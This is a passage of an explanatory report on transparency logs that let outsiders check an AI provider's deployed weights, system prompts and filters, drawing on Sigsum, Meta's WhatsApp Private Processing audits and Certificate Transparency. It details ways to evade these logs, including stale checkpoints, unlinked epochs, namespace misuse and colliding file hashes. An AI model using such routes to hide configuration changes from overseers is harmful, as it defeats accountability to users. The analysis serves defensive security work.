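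If a file on the user's computer has the same name as a built-in policy, Sigsum's tools use the file instead. A provider's installer with permission to write to the policy folder could therefore substitute a weaker policy under a trusted name. Customers who want protection from the provider should get the policy from someone else, such as a consumer association, and check that the monitors they rely on accept the same log and witnesses.

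### Old checkpoints that still look valid

Even with honest witnesses, a provider can try to hide recent log entries from monitors. Sigsum's *checkpoint timestamp continued* (2021) describes this attack. Suppose the provider adds a harmful routing rule on Tuesday and gets the usual cosignatures, so customers' verifiers accept it. When a monitor asks for the newest checkpoint, the provider sends Monday's, which is genuine and fully cosigned. It can keep sending Monday's checkpoint, or release newer ones so slowly that the monitor never catches up. Nobody can prove misconduct afterwards, because the log stayed consistent and the witnesses did their job.

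Each cosignature includes the time, so a monitor can reject a checkpoint if its cosignatures are more than, say, an hour old. But a configuration log may go for days without a new entry, and the monitor has to be able to tell whether nothing has changed or the operator is hiding a change. The provider therefore has to request fresh cosignatures on an unchanged log, which the witness protocol allows as long as the root is the same. Valsorda's keyserver does this once a day when it has no new entries, so its monitors have to tolerate checkpoints up to a day old, and the operator could hide an entry from them for about that long.

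Monitors may need more cosignatures than verifiers do, because a provider could otherwise show one version of the log to some honest witnesses and another version to the rest. Valsorda warns that if verifiers accept three cosignatures out of ten, monitors must regularly receive at least eight. The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* does not yet specify how monitors should obtain the extra cosignatures.

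### Delay and offline witnesses

A provider that runs its log alone can release an urgent fix without waiting for anyone. With witnesses it loses some of that freedom.

In Sigsum's early design, witnesses checked each log about once a minute, and a cosigned checkpoint could take five to ten minutes. Now the log's server contacts the witnesses directly. A developer on the Sigsum mailing list planned to ask all of them at once, publish the checkpoint as soon as enough had signed, and skip any slow witness in the next round. Valsorda reports less than one second of added delay for the keyserver. The keyserver's log software, Tessera, waits at most five seconds by default, according to the source file *append_lifecycle.go*. A delay of a few seconds hardly matters to a provider that changes its configuration several times a day.

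Offline witnesses are a more serious problem. In January 2025 Simon Josefsson, who was preparing a software release, asked on the Sigsum mailing list whether to require every witness in the policy to sign instead of three out of five. Möller advised against it because a single offline witness would delay the next release. Users who already had a release would not notice, since their software checks the proof without a network connection.

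A quorum that doesn't need every witness makes such failures rare. If each of the example provider's four witnesses is online 99% of the time and their outages are unrelated, requiring all four signatures would block a release about 4% of the time, while the three-out-of-four rule would block one about 0.06% of the time. Outages can be related, though, because a fault in shared software could stop several witnesses at once.

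For emergencies, the provider could log a strict fallback filter in advance and keep the cosigned proof. If it had to block a dangerous kind of answer while the witnesses were offline, it could switch to that filter at once, because the proof would still be valid. It would then log the time of the switch once enough witnesses returned. This works for emergencies the provider has foreseen, but a fix written during the emergency would have to wait for the witnesses. If verifiers made an exception and accepted uncosigned entries, an attacker could use it too.

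### Which witnesses exist

The first attempt at a general network was OmniWitness, software from Google's TrustFabric team that volunteers ran to witness several logs, including Go's and Sigsum's. According to Transparency.dev, it was hard to keep the volunteers' software and lists of logs up to date. TrustFabric followed it with the ArmoredWitness, a small device with open-source hardware and software that a volunteer can install and largely leave alone. The device's firmware is in a public log, so the volunteer can check what it runs.

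Transparency.dev says trusted custodians hold 15 of these devices, but they are not 15 independent witnesses. It describes TrustFabric as the only organisation whose reputation backs the network. Möller pointed out on the Sigsum mailing list that Google chooses the custodians and controls the software updates. Josefsson's policy required signatures from three out of five such devices, so it depended on Google. Möller also told Josefsson on the list that it was unclear how reliable the devices would be.

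Witness Network helps logs and witnesses find each other. A witness must add a log's key before it can cosign for that log, and doing this by hand for every pair would be tedious. Witness Network therefore publishes shared lists of logs that witnesses follow automatically. To put the keyserver's log on the testing list, Valsorda submitted three lines with the log's public key, expected daily requests and a contact address. Several witnesses then added the log. Sigsum has since added support for these lists to its witness setup scripts.

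Most of the witnesses that follow the lists are for testing or staging, the trial stage before full service. The table combines the latest details from Google TrustFabric, IPng Networks' Certificate Transparency page, Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* and Rudberg.

| Operator | Witness | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Google TrustFabric | Little Garden | Testing |
| Google TrustFabric | Ring any bells? | Staging |
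| Google TrustFabric | Not yet named | Production, in preparation |
| IPng Networks | kladje | Testing |
| IPng Networks | krabbel | Staging |
| IPng Networks | paraaf | Production, under construction with no launch date |
| Geomys | Navigli | Staging |
| Glasklar Teknik, Mullvad VPN and Tillitis | One each | Production, in Sigsum's first production policy |

A provider should take these labels seriously. TrustFabric warns that nobody should rely on its testing witness, Little Garden, "for any reason", yet it is one of the three witnesses in the keyserver's policy. The Geomys witness, also in that policy, runs the latest development version of its software, and an outage doesn't alert anyone by phone. IPng's staging witness is more dependable. The company has tested it with 50,000 logs and promises to support it until December 2029, but changes its key every year, so any policy that names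 the witness needs a yearly update.

The three production witnesses are the obvious starting point, though Rudberg concedes that their operators share a parent company. The technical standards are also unfinished. Sigsum lists the cosignature format as stable, but the witness protocol is a release candidate and the trust policy format is still in progress.

An AI provider could try this arrangement now with the staging witnesses. For a log that controls what its servers may load, it would probably have to recruit universities or other organisations to run witnesses, or pay for a guaranteed service. TrustFabric invites enquiries about such a service, which would suit most providers but not Google, because TrustFabric is a Google team and cannot be an outside witness to the log of Google's models.

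## One outside company keeps the log for the provider

A provider that cannot find enough dependable witnesses can hand its log to one outside company. The provider then negotiates only one contract, with a company that already runs servers around the clock, and its customers' software checks only one outside signature. The outside company holds the signing key, so the provider cannot rewrite the log and sign the new version by itself. Meta has used this arrangement since 2025 for AI features in WhatsApp, with the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare operating the log.

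WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the people in a chat can read them. But a model that summarises unread messages has to see the text, and large models usually run on servers. In April 2025 Meta announced a system to address this, Private Processing, which runs the models in confidential virtual machines. The processor encrypts these machines' memory so that even the owner of the hardware should be unable to read it. The processor also signs a measurement of the software it has loaded, and the phone accepts the machine only if Cloudflare has signed a matching hash.

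Meta hired two security firms to examine the system before launch, so its faults are unusually well documented. Trail of Bits's *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes a month's work by six consultants, 12 engineer-weeks in all, with full access to the source code. They made 28 findings, eight of high severity. By the end of their follow-up checks, Meta had resolved 16, partly resolved four and left eight open. NCC Group's *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) reports a parallel review that took 115 person-days and produced 21 findings, of which Meta fixed 16.

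### What Meta puts in the log

Meta's technical white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025, updated to version 3 on 20 October 2026) lists five types of logged item, which Meta calls artifacts.

| Type | What it is | Who can inspect it |
|---|---|---|
| Binaries | The system images and programs that run in the virtual machines | Eligible researchers |
| Revocation lists | Lists of items that phones should no longer accept | Eligible researchers |
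| Authorised host identities | Certificates of the processors that Meta uses | Eligible researchers |
| Models | The weights | Private |
| System prompts | The standing instructions to the models | Private |

Each kind of item has its own namespace, a separately numbered series of entries. The twelve namespaces include ones for prompts, the language model, the thresholds of "integrity checks" and a list of trending topics. Together they cover the weights, the system prompt, the serving software and at least some filter settings, which make up most of a deployment configuration.

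The two private types shape the model's answers most, and monitors see only their hashes. Meta says the private items contain no code. According to Hess and colleagues, reviewers under contract could examine these items in 2025 if they signed a confidentiality agreement, but the white paper now says only that Meta maintains them internally. Bakos Lang and colleagues read the prompts from early 2025, two for summarising chats and one for checking the summaries, and judged them fit for their tasks, but their review does not cover any prompts Meta has logged since.

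Even the items that researchers can inspect take work to check, because researchers receive finished programs and cannot rebuild them from source code to confirm that the programs match the code. Hess and colleagues rated this a high-severity problem, and Meta had only partly resolved it by their last check.

The log includes host identities because of another finding. Attestation originally proved that a request had reached a genuine AMD processor, but not that the processor belonged to Meta. Anyone who extracted the signing key from any such chip could have used it to make a fake server look genuine. Meta now logs a hash of each chip's certificate. An outsider still can't confirm that the chip is in Meta's data centre, but can notice if a chip known to be compromised appears in the log.

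### From release to revocation

A new prompt or program goes through these steps before phones accept it:

1. Meta archives the item and sends its hash to Cloudflare.
2. Cloudflare checks that the hash is new and that its number, called an epoch, follows the last one. It then signs the hash together with the namespace, the epoch number and the time.
3. Meta stores the signature with the item, and the server presents it to any phone that connects.
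4. If the item is open to inspection, Meta releases it to researchers. When it contains a supplier's security fix that is still secret, Meta may hold it back, typically for up to 90 days.

"Typically" is a weaker commitment than Hess and colleagues had asked for. They wanted a firm maximum delay, and an independent reviewer to examine any withheld change and publicly attest to the result.

WhatsApp itself contains Cloudflare's public key and AMD's root key. When the phone connects, it sends a random number, and the server returns a certificate with the processor's signed report and Cloudflare's signatures. The report must include the phone's random number, which stops anyone from replaying an old one. The phone then accepts an item only if all of the following are true:

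- The item belongs to a namespace that the phone trusts for this purpose.
- The item has not expired.
- Cloudflare's signature on the item is valid.
- The server has supplied a valid revocation list, also signed by Cloudflare.
- The item is not on that list.

If a check fails, the phone closes the connection without sending any messages. The orchestrator, the program that receives the request, makes similar checks on the machines that run the models.

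Expiry and revocation limit how long anyone can reuse an old proof, a limit that witnesses alone do not provide. Meta replaces the system images weekly, and each expires after some weeks. The models expire after some months. To withdraw something sooner, Meta issues a revocation list every three hours, and Cloudflare's signature on each list is valid for 24 hours. If a rogue engineer keeps presenting the last list from before a withdrawal, that list will therefore stop working after about a day. Meta compiles the lists, so Cloudflare's signature is not evidence that they are complete. But researchers can read them and could see if Meta removed an item to use it again.

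These short lifetimes make the service dependent on Cloudflare. If Cloudflare stopped signing, the newest revocation list would be at most three hours old, so 21 to 24 hours later every phone would start rejecting every server and the AI features would stop working. An outage at a witness would only delay the next release.

According to Cloudflare's *Key Transparency Auditor*, the documentation for the service that Meta uses, the log rejects any hash it has already recorded. Under this rule, another provider that wanted to go back openly to last month's prompt, or renew an unchanged one before it expired, would have to change something in the file, such as a version number, to get a new entry.

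### Meta's case for two companies

In its reply to Trail of Bits, Meta argued that the design "requires collaboration between two distinct parties to compromise the system". This is a good argument if the wrongdoer is acting alone. A Meta engineer who controls the servers but has no Cloudflare signature cannot get a phone to accept altered software. A Cloudflare employee could sign the hash of a malicious program, but would have nowhere to run it. As Bakos Lang and colleagues explain, phones also encrypt their traffic to a key that Meta's gateway holds, so an interceptor would need to break into some of Meta's systems.

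The design also makes it much harder to leave a change out of the log, because the server won't load a prompt without a signed entry. This protection comes largely from the attested servers, which a provider that kept its own log could also build. Having Cloudflare sign the entries adds to it, because nobody at Meta can supply a missing signature.

Meta's argument applies to secret changes. Meta needs no accomplice for a change it is willing to log, because Cloudflare signs any new hash that an authorised Meta account submits and does not examine what the hash represents. Researchers might find a logged program that copied messages once they had the binary, but no outside reader of the log could detect a logged prompt that slanted the summaries. Bakos Lang and colleagues therefore advised Meta to limit how many people can submit items for signing.

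Neither review tested whether the two companies would act independently. Hess and colleagues excluded collusion between Meta and Cloudflare from their scope, and neither auditor examined Cloudflare's own software or how it protects its key. Bakos Lang and colleagues point out that Cloudflare's contract is with Meta, not with WhatsApp's users, who must rely on Cloudflare's fear of damaging its reputation. Both audits therefore assumed that the companies would act independently, which may well be a sound assumption, but the audits provide no evidence for it.

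### Finding 27 and the unlinked epochs

Finding 27 of the Trail of Bits review describes how the two companies could change the log's history if they cooperated. Cloudflare signs every epoch, but no epoch refers to the one before it, so the companies could replace an old entry without changing any later one. They could do this even if both had been honest when they made the original entry.

Hess and colleagues illustrate the problem with two readers. Reader A monitors the log as it grows. Reader B arrives later and wants a complete copy. Suppose the entry for epoch 41 was the hash of a program that leaked messages, and the companies have since replaced it with the hash of a harmless one:

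```
            Reader A saved        Reader B receives
epoch 41    hash of the leaky     hash of a harmless
            program               program
epoch 42    same                  same
epoch 43    same                  same
```

Both versions of epoch 41 have valid signatures. If A and B compare only the latest epoch, their copies will match, and they may conclude that they have the same log. They have to compare every epoch to find the mismatch.

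The recommended short-term fix is to include the previous digest in each new one:

```
D(X+1) = SHA256( D(X), T(X+1) )
```

Here T(X+1) is the new item, D(X) is the log's digest after epoch X, and SHA256 is a standard hash function. Now the substitution gives B a different digest for epoch 41. That digest is used to calculate the one for epoch 42, which is used to calculate the one for epoch 43, so B's latest digest also differs from A's. Comparing the latest digests is enough to expose a change anywhere in the history. As with any hash chain, this works only if somebody outside has saved a digest. For the longer term, Hess and colleagues suggest a Merkle tree, which would give short consistency proofs.

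Without a chain, B has to find someone whose copy of the log has no gaps, since the one missing epoch may be the one that changed. Comparing two full copies would then take a computer only moments, because a new revocation list every three hours comes to about 2,900 entries a year, and the other namespaces should add far fewer. With a chain, A could have missed epoch 41 and the latest digests would still disagree, provided A had saved one that came after the original entry. A chain would help ordinary users most. Without one, as Hess and colleagues note, users who wanted to check the log would have to keep every epoch their phones had ever received.

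Trail of Bits rated the finding as informational solely because collusion was out of scope. It is the most important of the 28 findings for anyone choosing a log operator.

Even with a chain, the companies could sign a hash for a few phones and never publish it, because the phone checks Cloudflare's signature on the hash but not whether the hash appears in the public log. Bakos Lang and colleagues objected to Meta's use of the term "inclusion proof" because there was only a signed statement, with no Merkle tree for an item to be included in. To catch an unpublished entry, someone would have to extract the statement from a phone and look for it in the log. Meta promised in its announcement to let users see details of how each secure session was set up, which could make such a search practical.

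Meta answered finding 27 by pointing to the need for two parties and added that future versions would allow cryptographic checks to replace trust in any particular third party. Trail of Bits left the finding marked unresolved.

Version 3 of the white paper does not appear to resolve it either. In a footnote, Meta calls the record "not a Merkle-tree-based transparency ledger but a simple log", which rules out the long-term fix. Meta promises that the log will have unique items, timestamps and rising epoch numbers, but does not promise a link between epochs. The signed message that Bakos Lang and colleagues describe has five fields (a version number, namespace, timestamp, epoch and hash) and none for a previous digest. Cloudflare's current documentation likewise describes a signature over the time, the epoch number and the digest.

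The same documentation forbids publishing an epoch twice, a rule that would block the substitution in the two-reader example. But Cloudflare enforces the rule in its own software, and an outsider cannot verify from the log that Cloudflare has always followed it.

### Ways around an honest log

Without Cloudflare's help, Meta's own staff or an intruder in its systems could have used any of several other flaws to serve something that the main log did not properly record.

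NCC Group's review described the simplest flaw. The phone's software checked the log signature if the server supplied one, but otherwise printed a message and carried on. A server could therefore avoid the log by omitting the signature. The code already contained a comment that this exception had to be removed, and Meta removed it by April 2025.

Finding 20 of the Trail of Bits review, rated high, was that phones did not check which namespace an entry came from. A Meta engineer could have logged a malicious image in a test log that nobody monitored and used that signature on real users. Opening a second log with the same witnesses would work the same way. Meta responded with a list of trusted namespaces. Hess and colleagues still wanted phones to accept only the namespace for the service they were contacting, and the policies Meta describes in version 3 require this.

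Finding 21 was that entries never expired. Even after researchers exposed a flaw in an image and Meta replaced that image, an engineer could have restored the old one, with its genuine signature, and used the flaw to extract messages. NCC Group found this problem independently. Meta first set a 90-day limit for every type of item. By the time of Trail of Bits' later check, it had shortened the limit for system images to three weeks.

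Finding 23 shows how a small configuration mistake can disable a log. When a server loaded a model or prompt, a separate program checked it against its log signature. The main service was supposed to start only if that check succeeded, but a setting made it wait only for the check to finish, whatever the result. When Hess and colleagues altered an item as a test, the checking program reported an error and stopped, but the main service started anyway, with no sign of trouble visible to users. Meta fixed the dependency, and in a repeat test the service did not start.

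Finding 19 is still open in Trail of Bits' final results, although the report's own summary counts it among the resolved issues. A private item can contain several files. Meta hashed the contents of each file and then hashed those results in alphabetical order of the filenames, but left out the names themselves. In the reviewers' example, two sets of files have the same hash:

```
Set 1
  summarize_long_conversations.json     LONG PROMPT
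  summarize_short_conversations.json    SHORT PROMPT

Set 2
  ignored.json                          LONG PROMPT
  summarize_long_conversations.json     SHORT PROMPT

Hash of either set:
  SHA256( SHA256(LONG PROMPT) | SHA256(SHORT PROMPT) )
```

If Meta logs the first set and loads the second, the server uses the short prompt for long conversations, but the log entry still matches. An engineer could also hide a harmful file among the harmless ones under a name that the software ignores. Reviewers would probably give it little attention, and the engineer could then rename it on the live server.

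Meta replied that private items cannot run code and that its internal reviews make the attack less feasible. This addresses the reviewers' worst case, in which a disguised model file takes over the machine, but not a switched prompt, which changes the answers without running any code. A provider can fix this with little effort by packing the files into a single archive that preserves their names and logging the archive's hash.

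Moving the log to another company would have prevented none of these faults, because they were all in software that Meta wrote. Of the two review teams, Trail of Bits rated the namespace problem high and the missing expiry informational, while NCC Group rated the related namespace problem low and the missing expiry medium. Trail of Bits' findings do not include the bypass for missing signatures. A provider that copies Meta's design should probably pay for more than one review, and should follow Trail of Bits' advice to alter each type of item in turn and confirm that the server or the phone rejects it.

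### Cloudflare as auditor of WhatsApp's key directory

Cloudflare had already worked for WhatsApp in a different role. To encrypt a message to Alice, Joe's phone needs Alice's public key, which it gets from WhatsApp's directory. If someone slipped a false key into the directory, they could read messages meant for Alice. WhatsApp therefore keeps the directory as a hash tree, and since September 2024 Cloudflare has checked the tree's history. Meunier and Galicer explain the procedure in *Cloudflare helps verify the security of end-to-end encrypted messages*.

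At regular intervals WhatsApp adds the latest changes to the tree and sends Cloudflare a line like this one, shortened here:

```
1001/d0bb...dc1a/e100...d411
```

The line contains the epoch number, the previous root hash and the new root hash. Cloudflare confirms that it has not seen a different epoch 1001, adds the time and signs. Later, in a slower step, it fetches the changes and recomputes the tree to confirm that the new version only adds to the old one. The proofs are public, and anyone can repeat the check with Plexi, a free program from Cloudflare.

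Private Processing uses the same Cloudflare service, but gets less from it:

| | WhatsApp's key directory | Private Processing |
|---|---|---|
| Who keeps the log | WhatsApp | Cloudflare |
| Link to the previous epoch | Yes, through its root hash | None described |
| What Cloudflare checks | Epochs are unique and consecutive, and the tree only grows | Epoch numbers rise and hashes are new |
| What outsiders can recheck | Signatures and the growth of the tree | Signatures, and the hashes of any released items |

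In the key directory, one company writes the history and another checks it, much as a witness does. In Private Processing, Cloudflare keeps the history, and no named outsider is responsible for checking Cloudflare. The key directory, which is the older system, also has the link between epochs that finding 27 called for. Cloudflare built a chain of hashes in 2022 for Code Verify, a browser extension that compares the code of WhatsApp's website with a hash that Cloudflare holds, so technical difficulty hardly explains why Private Processing lacks the link.

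An AI provider with only one willing partner might do better to keep a Merkle-tree log itself and hire the partner to verify it, as WhatsApp does for its keys. The partner would also have to store a full copy, because otherwise the provider could make old entries unavailable. If the provider wants the partner to keep the log, it should still ask for a Merkle tree, so that other organisations can cosign the checkpoints and customers no longer have to depend on one outside signature.

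## Several independent operators keep the logs

WhatsApp's Private Processing can't run for long without Cloudflare. Certificate Transparency avoids depending on a single operator in this way. A certification authority must submit each certificate to at least two logs run by different organisations, but it can choose which ones. If one operator has an outage, closes down or refuses an entry, the authority can use another.

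The model has worked at a large scale. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz, 2026) reports that hundreds of authorities issue tens of millions of certificates a day. Outsiders found rogue certificates from the authority Symantec in the logs, and browsers have stopped trusting several authorities after problems that the logs helped to expose. An AI provider would be in the authority's position, logging configuration changes instead of certificates.

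### From certificate to signed promises

A certificate ties a website's name to the cryptographic key that the site uses. A new one usually takes this path:

1. The authority prepares a precertificate, which has the same contents as the final certificate but which browsers won't accept.
2. It sends the precertificate to two or more logs.
3. Each log returns a signed promise, formally a signed certificate timestamp, to add the precertificate to its Merkle tree within a set time. The limit is 24 hours for older logs and one minute for newer ones.
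4. The authority puts the promises inside the final certificate and gives it to the website.
5. When someone visits the site, the browser checks the promises against its own list of approved logs.

The promises exist because authorities issue certificates in seconds. Educated Guesswork's *A hard look at Certificate Transparency* (2023), a critical essay on the system, explains that waiting for a log to publish a new tree could have kept a website offline for up to a day. Putting the promises inside the certificate also meant that website owners didn't have to change anything.

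Google Chrome's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires two promises for a certificate valid for up to 180 days and three for a longer one. The promises must come from different logs, and at least two operators must run those logs. At least one of the logs must still be approved when the browser checks, but the others may have been retired since they signed. Android applies the same rule to apps.

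Apple words its rule differently, but the effect on operators is the same. When Apple requires two promises, it counts at most one per operator, and when it requires three, it counts at most two (Wilson, *Apple's Next CT Policy Update*, 2021). Treitz's 2026 survey of browsers gives the same numbers for Safari.

Both companies switch the check off on devices that have gone too long without an update. Chrome stops enforcing the rule if its list of logs is more than 70 days old. Apple's limit is 60 days, which an Apple engineer confirmed in a reply to Tong (2026), *Question Regarding CT Log List Validity in Apple's CT Policy*. Without this exception, an outdated device would reject valid certificates from logs that aren't on its list. But the exception also lets anyone who can block a device's updates for ten weeks disable the check.

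### The end of the Google requirement

For years Chrome required one of the promises to come from a log run by Google. *Chrome CT Policy Update* (O'Brien, 2022) describes this as an early precaution, taken when nobody knew how reliably logs would run once browsers depended on them. Educated Guesswork says more bluntly that the rule amounted to Chrome trusting Google to run its log honestly. The rule also made one operator indispensable, which a system of several logs should avoid.

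Apple was first to announce its rule on different operators, which applied to certificates issued from 21 April 2021. Wilson explained that letting every promise come from a single operator carries an inherent risk. Chrome dropped the Google requirement a year later, for certificates issued from 15 April 2022. O'Brien wrote that logs had become more reliable, that Chrome could now respond quickly when one changed, and that Chrome had started auditing the logs' promises. Chrome still wanted two operators in case an incident hit all of one operator's logs, or an operator decided to quit.

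Those reasons are about keeping the service running, and O'Brien's announcement doesn't mention collusion. The rule also makes collusion harder, but the authorities' use of their own logs shows that someone designing it mainly for that purpose would probably have written it differently.

Shortly before the new rule took effect, Google configured copies of Chrome older than version 100 to stop enforcing Certificate Transparency altogether, because they would otherwise have rejected certificates that had no promise from Google. An AI provider's customers could face the same problem if their verifiers had one operator's name built in.

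Many authorities also kept using Google's logs after the requirement to do so ended. *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard* (Valsorda, 2026) counted the promises in newly issued certificates. DigiCert was using its own logs and Google's, and Sectigo was pairing one of its own logs with one of Google's. Of the large authorities, only Let's Encrypt seemed to spread its certificates evenly over the available logs. An engineer at Google's own certification authority replied that, four years after the requirement ended, its submission software still needed an update to reflect the change.

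### Who runs the logs

Each log accepts only certificates that expire within a certain period, so operators have to open new ones regularly. DeBlasio (2025), in *Call for 2027 Log Shards*, confirmed a list of the logs that Chrome had accepted, or was about to accept, for certificates expiring in 2027. They belong to eight organisations:

| Operator | Logs for 2027 | Other role |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Argon, Xenon | Certification authority and maker of Chrome |
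| DigiCert | Wyvern, Sphinx | Certification authority |
| Sectigo | Elephant, Tiger | Certification authority |
| Let's Encrypt | Sycamore, Willow | Non-profit certification authority |
| TrustAsia | HETU | Certification authority |
| Cloudflare | Nimbus | Internet infrastructure company |
| Geomys | Tuscolo | Maintainer of open-source software |
| IPng Networks | Gouda, Halloumi | Small network operator |

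Treitz counts seven log operators trusted by Chrome and Firefox and eight trusted by Safari. The last two operators in the table are new, and were helped by a log design that is much cheaper to run. IPng's Certificate Transparency page names only three people as its log operators.

At least five of the eight are also certification authorities, so the companies under scrutiny keep much of the record themselves. They have an innocent reason to do so, since an authority can't issue certificates without promises from logs. Let's Encrypt says that operating logs helps keep its authority running, according to the summary of a talk at the Transparency.dev Summit's *CT* session.

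But neither Chrome's policy nor Apple's excludes an authority's own log from the count. A Sectigo certificate with one promise from Sectigo and one from Google satisfies both policies, although Google is the only outside organisation that has seen it. The security company Hardenize notes that an authority and two log operators could together produce a valid certificate that never becomes public, and that this would take fewer parties if the authority ran one of the logs.

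Chrome does little to verify that operators are independent of one another. Under Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy*, a new operator asserts its organisational independence just by applying, and must report any later change. McPherrin points out in *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight* that running a log requires no formal audit because outsiders can check its availability and correctness by watching it. But watching a log doesn't reveal who owns it or who can give orders to its staff.

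Separate companies can also depend on the same suppliers. In a discussion that followed *The Sunlight CT log implementation and monitoring API* (Valsorda, 2024), McPherrin inferred from public internet addresses that the logs of Let's Encrypt, DigiCert and TrustAsia all ran on Amazon's cloud. Hardenize warned that most logs used the same software, so a single critical flaw could have compromised several at once. More log software has become available since then, but Let's Encrypt and Geomys both use Sunlight, which Valsorda wrote with support from Let's Encrypt.

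Operators are also scarce. In early November 2025, three weeks before authorities could start issuing certificates that expired in 2027, Sectigo was the only operator whose 2027 logs were fully usable on Apple's devices. For a second operator, an authority would have had to rely on a few 2026 logs whose date ranges extended slightly into January 2027. Apple approved logs from six more operators in time, but Bailey Basile of Apple complained in DeBlasio's thread about having to "BEG for shards every Fall" (a shard is a log for one period).

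Apple also requires at least one promise from a log of the older type, according to a Sectigo engineer in Valsorda's 2026 thread. Let's Encrypt, Geomys and IPng run only the newer type, so promises from those three alone are not enough for an Apple device.

Google has an unusual number of roles in this system. It issues certificates, runs logs, checks whether other operators keep their promises and decides which logs Chrome accepts. Its policy allows it to remove a log "at any time, and for any reason". A certificate authority can do without any one log operator, but it needs the approval of the big browser makers.

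### What happened when logs failed

Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* counts 23 failures between 2016 and 2025. Sixteen were fatal, meaning the log could not continue as a trusted log.

| Failure | Fatal | Not fatal |
|---|---|---|
| The log never added a certificate it had promised to add | 6 | 0 |
| The log added certificates too late | 0 | 5 |
| The log was down for several days | 3 | 2 |
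| The log signed inconsistent checkpoints | 4 | 0 |
| The log lost data | 1 | 0 |
| An entry didn't match the tree | 1 | 0 |
| An intruder may have obtained the signing key | 1 | 0 |

Ayer blames six failures on promising to add a certificate and only adding it later, and suspects the same cause in four more. Another six came from unsuitable data storage. Both large and small companies had these problems. In November 2023, an outage at Cloudflare kept thousands of certificates out of its log past the deadline, according to Educated Guesswork, and Google has missed a deadline at least once. The newer design that Let's Encrypt has adopted avoids this failure.

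A single wrong bit can force a log to close. On 30 June 2021 Ayer's monitoring service computed a root hash for DigiCert's Yeti 2022 log that differed from the signed one. As Ayer recounts in *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021), the fault was in entry 65,562,066. Flipping each bit of that entry's hash in turn showed that one had changed before DigiCert signed the tree, probably because of a hardware error or a cosmic ray. DigiCert couldn't correct the tree without contradicting its signed checkpoint, and it couldn't find a certificate that matched the damaged hash. The log had to close, but no website was affected.

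The most serious security failure happened on 2 May 2020, when an intruder broke into the servers of another DigiCert log, CT2. Rowley (2020) reported it the next day in *CT2 Log Compromised via Salt Vulnerability*. The intruder exploited a newly disclosed flaw in Salt, a server management program, which was reachable from the public internet. DigiCert doubted that the intruder had noticed the log's signing key, because the intruder was openly using the machines for other things. But it couldn't prove that the key was safe, so it asked browsers to stop trusting the log.

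Anyone with that key could have signed a promise for a certificate that never entered the log. Even so, Chrome retired the log rather than rejecting it, so most of its old promises still counted towards the required number. O'Brien (2020) explained in *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2* that rejection would have broken millions of certificates. Every affected certificate also contained a promise from another approved log, which browsers would rely on from then on.

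Someone asked why Chrome would still count promises made in the day or so after the break-in. O'Brien answered that an earlier cut-off would have broken valid certificates without protecting anyone, because those certificates already needed a promise from another log. O'Brien added that Chrome can't tell an accident from deliberate misconduct, so it responds to nearly every log failure the same way.

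A log's key may have been stolen and the log closed within days, but the web kept working. This is the best evidence for having several operators. However, once one of two logs has failed, the evidence that a certificate is public depends on the honesty of the other log's operator.

An error in a log can also create problems for the certificate authorities that use it. In the thread *Wyvern 2026h1 contains certificates beyond expiry range* (2025), DigiCert said it had reconfigured logs that were accepting certificates with expiry dates outside the logs' published ranges. GoDaddy, an authority that had used one of those logs, then had to file an incident report on 5,079 certificates. Chrome was still withdrawing logs that summer, as Ibarra Lopez (2025) announced in *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome*.

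### The collusion that nobody has proved

None of the causes in Ayer's tally is deliberate misconduct by an operator, and neither Treitz nor Educated Guesswork cites a proven case of an authority colluding with a log. This is reassuring about the operators' general conduct, but it is weaker evidence against rare, targeted attacks because the system has limited means of detecting them.

Suppose a corrupt authority issues a false certificate for a bank and persuades two log operators to sign promises to log it, which they don't intend to keep. The victim's browser accepts the certificate because no major browser asks for an inclusion proof. Asking the log for one would tell its operator which site the person was visiting. The bank's monitor reads both logs and finds nothing, and only the victim's browser ever receives the false certificate and the signed promises that would prove the fraud.

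Treitz tested this kind of attack with Tamarin, a program that searches a model of a protocol for attacks and can prove that none exists. The test checked whether the evidence would always identify the guilty parties and never implicate an innocent one. Certificate Transparency passed if the logs and the monitor were honest. With a dishonest log, Tamarin found an attack in which the log hides the certificate from an honest monitor, so the monitor cannot identify the guilty parties.

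Treitz also tested two proposed remedies. Letting browsers and monitors compare checkpoints still required an honest log, because a log that leaves out a certificate can show everyone the same checkpoint, so a comparison may find nothing wrong. Sending the promises to an auditor removed the need for an honest log, because the auditor can look for each promised certificate in the log.

Chrome does a version of this, as Educated Guesswork describes. It takes a small sample of connections and checks whether Google already knows the promises, by default through a lookup that hides which promise Chrome is checking. If Google should know a promise but doesn't, Chrome uploads the certificate. This would probably expose a false certificate used against many people. A false certificate used against only one person would probably escape the sample, and an attacker who controls that person's connection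 might block the report anyway. The method also requires trusting Google as the auditor.

### The web's next design

In February, Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) announced a plan to replace this arrangement for certificates that can withstand quantum computers. Quantum-resistant signatures are much larger than today's, so a certificate containing several of them slows every connection.

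*Welcome to mtcs@, and what we hope MTCs will look like* (DeBlasio, 2026) outlines a plan in which each authority keeps and signs a log of its own certificates. A different organisation must keep and sign a full copy of that log, called a mirror. Chrome will normally accept a certificate only with both signatures. *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store* (Clements, 2026) sets the same rule for the trial phase, in which Chrome expects mirrors to be online at least 99% of the time and to stay within a few minutes of the original. The first production stage is due in early 2027.

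DeBlasio says finding enough log capacity has been difficult for years because there are "few incentives to operate a CT log". So, at least at first, authorities will have to run mirrors that all other authorities can use.

The main example of several independent operators is therefore moving towards a log that the monitored party keeps itself, while an outsider holds a copy. The new rule is stricter in one respect, because an authority can't act as its own mirror. But it still requires only one outside organisation, and a Sectigo certificate with a promise from Google already has one today.

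### Several logs for AI providers

An AI version would need perhaps four organisations willing to run logs. Current certificate log operators are obvious candidates because they already have software and experience. Universities and insurers that cover AI failures could also run logs, since universities could use the records for research and insurers could use them to settle claims.

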